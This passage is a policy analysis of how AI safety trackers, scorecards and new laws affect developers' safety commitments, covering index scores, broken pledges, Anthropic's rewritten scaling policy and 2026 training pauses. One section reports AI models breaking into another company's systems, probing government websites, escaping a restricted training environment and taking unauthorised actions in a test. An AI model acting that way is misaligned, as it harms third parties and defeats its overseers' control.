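The rise in 2024 came at least partly from companies disclosing more. The researchers had asked each company to write a report on itself, and in these reports the companies gave information they had never made public before on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Every company that had also been in the first edition disclosed something new. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, including how much computing power companies had used to train their models.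 Because the companies wrote these reports for the index, this is good evidence that an AI tracker can get developers to disclose more.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported a lower average score, but that does not prove that any single company became more secretive. The researchers had added several companies, including xAI, which scored 14. They had also replaced many of the questions, with new ones on how developers acquire data and monitor the use of their models, so a developer that was as open as before could have lost points.

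Comparing only the six companies that were in all three editions removes the effect of newcomers. AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The other five are large, and all of them lost points between 2024 and 2025. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Their average loss was about 11 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole, but their median loss was only 6 because Meta accounts for more than half of the five companies' combined loss.

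A change in who compiled the evidence does not explain these losses either. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic did not write one in 2025. But Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own in both years, and they lost almost 13 points on average.

Nobody can say exactly how many points companies lost because of the new questions, since the researchers did not score the 2024 reports against the 2025 list. But all five companies faced the same new questions, so those alone are unlikely to explain why Amazon lost 2 points and Meta lost 29. Meta probably did become much less open. Companies also clearly stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its 2025 score was still far above its first one.

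### Staying off the bottom

Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They point to the 2025 ranking, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

The argument about high ranks is fairly convincing, because the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model may want to know what data went into it, so openness could attract customers to IBM in a way that it would not attract users to ChatGPT. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to. The large developers would presumably have disclosed more if it had brought them business.

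It is less clear that the five large developers are trying to stay off the bottom. DeepSeek and Alibaba also finished in the middle without writing a report for the researchers, so a developer can evidently do so with no special effort. Meta fell from first among the six companies in 2023 to last in 2025, and does not appear to have tried hard to keep its position. The five may simply have similar reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits over copyright in their training data.

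### Six companies over four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times. For each edition, its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators in six areas, and a panel of six to eight outside experts assigns letter grades based on that evidence. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. The table shows the six companies that were in every edition.

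| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
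| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The six original companies' average score rose from 1.25 to 1.63 in a year and a half, but the average for all companies shows no progress because the newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, pulled it back down. Most of the improvement came early. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since July 2025, and five of the six companies scored lower in July 2026 than in the previous edition, though all of these drops except xAI's were small or only partly reversed an earlier rise.

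Letter grades make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in the July 2026 report because its score dropped by 0.03, and one passage in that report still has the grade as C+.

Changes in the grading explain some of the bigger jumps. The Future of Life Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 in the first edition to 34 in the second, so the large gains between those two editions are weak evidence of improvement. In December 2025, the institute gave its graders an explanation of Chinese AI law for the first time, because it worried that they had been judging Chinese companies by American habits of publishing documents voluntarily. Z.ai's score then rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, more than any Western company's. At least part of that rise probably came from the explanation rather than from any change at the two companies. Both scores fell in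 the next edition, which kept the explanation, so it cannot be the only cause.

### Better documents and weaker promises

The overall scores don't show the large difference between areas. The next table converts the six companies' letter grades into points and averages them. The averages are slightly rough because letter grades round the underlying scores, but the pattern is clear.

| Area | December 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
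|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| Information sharing | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Risk assessment | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.6 | 1.5 | -0.1 |

Almost all of the improvement is in safety frameworks and information sharing, where a company can raise its grade by publishing documents. Scores did not improve for risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies have actually carried out, or for current harms, which covers how safely their models behave. This is consistent with the theory that companies find it much easier to keep commitments to disclose information than commitments about their conduct.

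Human uplift trials, an expensive kind of safety test, seem to have become rarer. In these trials, researchers give some volunteers access to a model and others none, and measure how much the model helps with the steps of something dangerous, such as making a weapon. In 2024, reviewers singled out OpenAI's uplift studies as notable. In December 2025, the institute criticised Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of testing. In the July 2026 edition, none of the nine companies had run one on the model the panel graded.

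The comparison between editions has weaknesses. In 2026, the institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents to the current harms area, which may have lowered grades there. Models also became much more capable between editions, so a company had to do more testing to earn the same grade for risk assessment.

A developer's grade for its safety framework can rise even when the developer has weakened a promise. The July 2026 edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet in the same edition, Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

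The reviewers gave reasons for this, crediting Anthropic with detailed definitions and risk tiers and with arranging outside reviews, and Meta with careful thinking about how its models could cause harm. A framework can improve in all these ways while losing the clause that would burden the company most. A single letter grade lets the improvements offset the lost clause, so a reader who follows only the grades will not notice the loss. The institute did report the retreat prominently in its text, and it could also show withdrawn promises on a separate line next to each grade.

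The retreat fits the prediction that companies under scrutiny will weaken promises that are easy to rewrite, but scrutiny may not have caused it. Competition between developers had also intensified, and legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, which gave companies a reason to revise their frameworks anyway.

### Does anyone inside the companies care?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, when at first there was little or no interest, and said this "shows that they care."

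Participation has grown since 2024, when only xAI and Zhipu answered the questions. OpenAI refused to take part that year, and the other three companies pointed to material that was already public. OpenAI joined in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed that December. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, but xAI stopped, and the share of companies taking part fell from 63% to 56%.

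The institute had also made it easier to take part and lowered the grades of companies that refused. Its first survey had 85 questions, and later ones have had about 35. In 2024, a company that did not answer lost one grade step in the area now called information sharing, and participation has since become one of that area's indicators. So grades for information sharing improved partly because more companies answered the survey. A company might also answer because its communications staff want a better grade, without any effect on the people who build and test its models. Z.ai has answered all four surveys but has not published a safety framework.

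Whistleblowing policies provide firmer evidence of influence. These are company rules for how staff can report dangers without being punished, and nearly half of the survey's questions are about them. In December 2025 the institute noted that Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to release a public version soon. Anthropic had done so by the next edition, when it and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with a published policy. The institute had repeatedly asked the same questions, so it may deserve some of the credit, though employees and lawmakers were pressing for the same thing.

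Here too, publishing a policy is easier than following it. The panel found that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not treat whistleblowers as their written rules required.

### Whose idea of safety?

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. When it released the July 2025 edition, it quoted Tegmark as saying that the results showed self-regulation "simply isn't working" and calling for binding safety standards. Bad grades support that argument, and although the institute's staff do not award the grades, they choose the experts and prepare the evidence. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

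One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company that refuses to sign may be less cautious, or it may disagree with the institute about policy. No company promised any government that it would support such a ban, so this indicator doesn't measure whether companies keep their commitments.

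This bias matters more for a single grade than for a trend. If the graders are equally strict every time, a company's improvement is still measured by the same standard. But the institute added the statement partway through the series, and the panel has changed too. Four experts (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) graded in the first, third and fourth editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the trend using only these four. Publishing the average of the graders who stayed on would show that trend without revealing anyone's marks.

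Mistral, the French developer that came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises its practice of releasing model weights for anyone to download and adapt. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also sees a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

People disagree about whether open weights make the world safer, and the index largely favours one side. One indicator rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, which a company that releases the weights can hardly do. In 2024, reviewers also criticised Meta for releasing the weights of its most advanced models.

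Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so. Releasing its model weights openly does not excuse this, because it could publish a framework either way. Mistral also scores poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, even though developers of open models score above average there. It was among the bottom three in 2025, after losing 37 points in a year. It had not written its own report that year, which may explain some of the loss.

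### Scores without a comparison group

Neither index has an untracked group of similar developers for comparison, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much tracking changed them. The six companies in the AI Safety Index gained 0.38 points between the first and latest editions. The index's effect would be 0.08 points if the Seoul deadline and new laws would have raised scores by 0.30 anyway, but 0.58 points if competition would otherwise have lowered them by 0.20.

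Score changes can still be evidence against the claim that public grading is enough to make developers keep their promises. If it were, Z.ai would have published its framework long ago, and the panel would have seen more improvement in testing. Score changes are also useful where they can be traced directly to the tracker, as with the facts that companies published in the reports they wrote for the transparency index.

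Z.ai had been in the AI Safety Index since 2024 and Alibaba Cloud only since December 2025, but in July 2026 they scored almost the same, 0.88 and 0.87. If grading had a large effect on Chinese developers, Z.ai's two extra rounds might have put it further ahead. This comparison involves only two companies, so it is very weak evidence.

New questions can be more useful because they show how developers perform on matters that nobody has graded before. The drop in transparency scores in 2025 could mean that the new questions were harder, or that companies had learned to answer the old ones without becoming more open in general. To tell these explanations apart in a future edition, the researchers could write 40 new questions of similar difficulty, publish 20 at random, and keep the other 20 secret. They would score companies on all 40 immediately and again a year later. If companies improved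 by five points on the published questions and by one on the secret ones, the four-point difference would be a fair estimate of grading's effect. This would work even with only a dozen companies, because each company would be compared with itself.

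## What developers did after a broken commitment was made public

Average scores rarely show why a developer changed, but the dates of individual cases can help. A complaint cannot have caused a repair that came before it, and a repair made within days of a complaint is worth examining more closely. The table lists nine cases from 2023 to 2025. In eight of them, outsiders accused a developer of breaking a promise. In the ninth, journalists exposed a hidden practice involving OpenAI's exit agreements.

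| Case | What the developer had promised | Who raised the problem | The developer's reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computing power | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 for research on controlling far more capable AI | A departing team leader and the press, May 2024 | The promise covered safety work across the company | OpenAI's account of the promise, after about three months |
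| OpenAI, exit agreements | Nothing specific | The press, May 2024 | An apology | It freed most former staff within about a week and published a whistleblowing policy five months later |
| OpenAI, rewards for finding flaws | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, including flaws in models | An independent researcher, by July 2024 | None known | A limited reward scheme for one product's safeguards, a year later |
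| Meta and Microsoft, self-replication tests | Tests of whether models can copy themselves | The same researcher | Meta said it ran related tests | No known change |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | A report on each significant new model | The press | It had tested the tool rigorously | A report after 22 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same, and openness about outside testers | The press in April 2025, then 60 British parliamentarians in August | The release was "experimental"; later, that it was keeping its promises | A short report after 22 days, a longer one after 34, and testers' names after five months |
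| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | A report on each significant new model | The press, April 2025 | It was "not a frontier model" | No dedicated report |
| xAI, safety framework | A framework by February 2025 | The Midas Project | None known | A full version six months late |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Public reporting of capabilities and risks | Researchers at rival companies and the press, from July 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities | A system card dated six weeks after release |

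These cases drew attention, so they leave out breaches that nobody noticed and any that a company quietly fixed after a private email. Journalists also write far more about OpenAI and Google than about most other signatories. The cases show some of the ways companies respond to exposure, but the share that ended in repair is a poor estimate of how often companies repair broken commitments in general.

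### Reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card and said the model beat rival systems on common tests "by meaningful margins". On 3 April a Google director told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow at the production launch. But TIME reports that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit. Google published the card a week later.

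The press may have hurried Google, or Google may just have been following its usual release stages. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, the card appeared on the day Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview". Still, preview came before the production launch that the director had named, so the criticism could have brought the card forward.

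The card also gave little detail, and a governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its account of the safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page document that described specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter, which 60 members of both houses of Parliament signed. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model, with dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter came out on 29 August, four months after the longer report, so it cannot have prompted that report.

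Publicity did bring out new facts. Google had earlier left a press question about government testing unanswered. It now told TIME that its testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the public release, which an outsider could not have learned from Google's reports.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a system card the same day and said that it had given the British institute early access. If the letter contributed to this, it changed what Google did as well as what it published. But Google may have been responding to new laws, since European rules on the most capable models had taken effect in August and California had passed its own law in September. The letter's signatories also had less power than the parliamentary committee that pressed British universities,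 and they had set no date for a hearing.

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to its highest-paying subscribers in February 2025. It published the tool's safety report 22 days later, around the time it made the tool available on cheaper plans. Both companies thus published their safety reports with the next stage of the release, which suggests that they dated the release from a later stage than their critics did.

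xAI took longer. Its placeholder framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months, and the Midas Project pointed out in May that the new deadline had passed as well. The full version carries the date 20 August. The tracker may have had some influence, but xAI had also just agreed to the safety chapter of a European code of practice, which requires a framework. The company's system card for Grok 4, released in July, bears the same August date. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report for the model. Either the card went online later than its date or the reporters missed it, a question that an archive of dated copies would have settled.

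### Arguing about the wording

A company can also answer an accusation by denying that the promise applied. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because its reasoning models did better on many tests. The White House text gives some support to that defence, since it covers only models more powerful than those already released. Google could not easily use the same defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had advertised as better than its rivals, so it argued that the model was "experimental". Neither argument would have worked if the companies had promised to publish a report before any member of the public could use a new model.

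The early White House promises led to similar disputes. A year after the companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the findings of Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies for the site AI Lab Watch. OpenAI paid outsiders to find flaws in its software but excluded flaws in its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman considered OpenAI's exclusion a breach but conceded that the promise was vague enough for such a scheme to "arguably" comply.

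He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks without human help, which might be a precursor to self-copying. A partial substitute like this is hard for a tracker to grade because it is some evidence of care but not the test Meta had promised.

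In July 2025 OpenAI offered vetted researchers up to $25,000 for defeating the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. This addressed part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, but a year had passed, and the company had a practical reason to want the help because it was treating the agent as potentially dangerous in biology for the first time.

### Promises about conduct

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its "superalignment" team is the clearest case of a developer not visibly fixing a broken commitment after it became public. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, and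 people who knew its work told journalists that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

US senators asked OpenAI about the promise that July. The company answered that it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not one team. This interpretation made the promise easier to keep, and OpenAI supplied no breakdown that would let anyone check whether it had been kept. There is no evidence that safety researchers got more computing power.

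The exit agreements had a different outcome. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days, and the company soon told most former staff that it would not hold them to that promise. In October it published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute later noted that OpenAI published the policy only after the press exposed the restrictive clauses.

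OpenAI changed its conduct, and its repair was the fastest of the nine. The change was easy to make because freeing people to speak delays no product. OpenAI also had to worry about its current staff, who would face the same terms if they left. By the time the written policy appeared, whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can punish companies for silencing them. OpenAI had apologized and released people from the terms before that complaint became public, so those two steps are better evidence that staff and the press can force a change without a regulator.

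Across the nine cases, whether a company repaired a broken commitment was more closely related to how much the repair demanded than to how much publicity the breach received. Most of the late reports eventually appeared, since the companies had apparently already run many of the tests and only had to write them up. The computing-power promise drew at least as much attention as Grok 4's missing card, but keeping it would have taken scarce chips from OpenAI's products. A company can also fall short of a testing promise less visibly by rushing the tests, which a later report cannot fix. OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, and an employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

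### What Anthropic removed from its framework

So far, companies have mostly argued about what their commitments meant and left the text unchanged. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, described earlier, from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the older commitment was weaker than many people thought.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones.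 Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Several other things went at the same time:

- The old policy required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model at a future capability level. This is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- Anthropic had promised a documented case that it had controlled the risks once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The new policy removes that threshold and keeps only a higher one, at which AI could fit two years of past AI progress into one.
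- Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear among the risks, and neither do cyber operations, which the company had previously been assessing.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. It also added a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some unreleased models. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will publicly grade itself on them.

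Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, since a study by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

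These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if it stopped while careless rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI adds that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

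Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. GovAI argues that the public promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting high risk will not cause the same outcry. It also says that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should have been campaigning harder for it.

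The argument about competition is serious, but it would have been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. Since then, Anthropic had become more likely to have to keep it. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the safeguards would become much more expensive. This is close to what the model in the theory section predicts for promises that are easy to rewrite. Scrutiny may have added to the pressure, but Anthropic's explanation would hold even without a tracker.

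Anthropic also says that its original policy pushed it to build better filters and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the timing and suggests that a commitment can do some good before the developer withdraws it.

### If rivals do not keep to theirs

The idea that one developer's safeguards may depend on another's predates Anthropic's rewrite. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's framework, revised two months later, has a much stricter clause. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not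 meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta included a different kind of exception in its framework from the same period, promising to guard its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Anthropic's version 3.0 works the other way round and lists when the company will hold back:

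| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
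| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose four developers are equally capable, and three of them are careful. The first row does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because the fourth developer is careless. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay in this situation, which looks rather like the actual race. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

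Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival can also trigger one another. If one company has no safeguards, a second may lower its own in response, and a third may then cite the second to justify doing the same. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but a single careless developer could still weaken several frameworks. The Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case has no exception for what rivals do.

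The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

### Pauses that no tracker demanded

Within months of those findings, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, but only some of its restraint came from its framework. The framework explains the restrictions on Astra, whereas the pause applied to training on the latest models that the company meant to release. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the Astra finding and an earlier incident, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

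During an internal test in July, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and later introduced much closer monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures burdened OpenAI at a bad time. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth compared with Anthropic's.

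Yicai also quotes sceptics. Some asked what evidence would show users that OpenAI had made its systems safer. Others suspected marketing or wondered whether "paused for safety" would become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's detailed list of new controls makes these cynical explanations less likely, but an outsider cannot rule them out.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents of its own. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after its agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links that pause to a model's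 escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

These pauses followed incidents, and none of the companies mentioned a tracker or scorecard when explaining them. The companies also faced other pressures at the time. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours and that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look trustworthy. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity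 risks* (2026), an article on a congressman's website.

The incidents are probably the main cause, since they came first and the companies changed the systems that had failed. The statement may have made stopping easier, because executives could see from it that many of their own researchers wanted the option of going slower. Its signatories had not asked any company to stop on its own.

Anthropic's next step is harder to attribute to an accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the announcement, as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.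 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

Six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are, as Amodei wrote, rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles that he wants Congress to turn into law. He also gives a commercial reason for being seen as responsible. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. His evidence is his own experience, but if he is right, skilled staff are better able than most customers to hold companies to their commitments.

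Critics wanted more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had told Fortune after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the November essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

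In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it then held back twice within the same year. Version 3.0 of its policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its main rivals are all careful, and Amodei gave neither as the reason for the November delay. A tracker that compared the company's conduct with its written policy would not have counted that delay as a kept promise, or counted starting training on schedule as a broken one.

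## Trackers with a law or regulator behind them

When companies made most of the promises described so far, they faced no penalty for breaking them. Since 2025, governments have begun to add penalties, mostly without writing detailed safety rules of their own. A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, which lets the state enforce rules the company wrote. A law can also forbid false statements about safety, which covers promises that no statute mentions. Under either kind of law, a watchdog that finds a breach can report it to an official.

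### California's SB 53

California's governor approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has to:

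1. publish a safety framework and comply with it;
2. publish a report on each new model no later than the day it deploys the model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played (a system card will do);
3. publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
4. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or about whether it follows its framework, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith;
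5. report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The developer decides how to handle each one, so it must describe its thresholds but can set them where it likes. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out that the law simply requires companies to develop and commit to their own plan.

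Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A California Legislature analysis lists the cut among several late amendments. Others added the exemption for good-faith statements and made companies' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential.

One of the most useful parts of SB 53 for trackers is its definition of "deploy". A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In the earlier invented example, selected customers got the model on 4 May and the system card came out on 1 June. Under SB 53 that card would be 28 days late, unless the customers were mainly testing the model. Google's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only "experimental" would also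 be hard to defend, since the company had opened the model to hundreds of millions of users.

The Attorney General can also get evidence that trackers cannot. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to explain the removal and keep the full text for five years. If employees who manage severe risks have reasonable cause to suspect a breach, the company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General.

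### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

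The European Union combines a voluntary code with a compulsory law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a framework and follow it. Those that refuse, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

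The code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. Every signatory with such a model has to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the code is less helpful to trackers, because the developer gives its full framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and has to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, so it may have given the AI Office a document that trackers can't see.

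| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with the code as a way to comply | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

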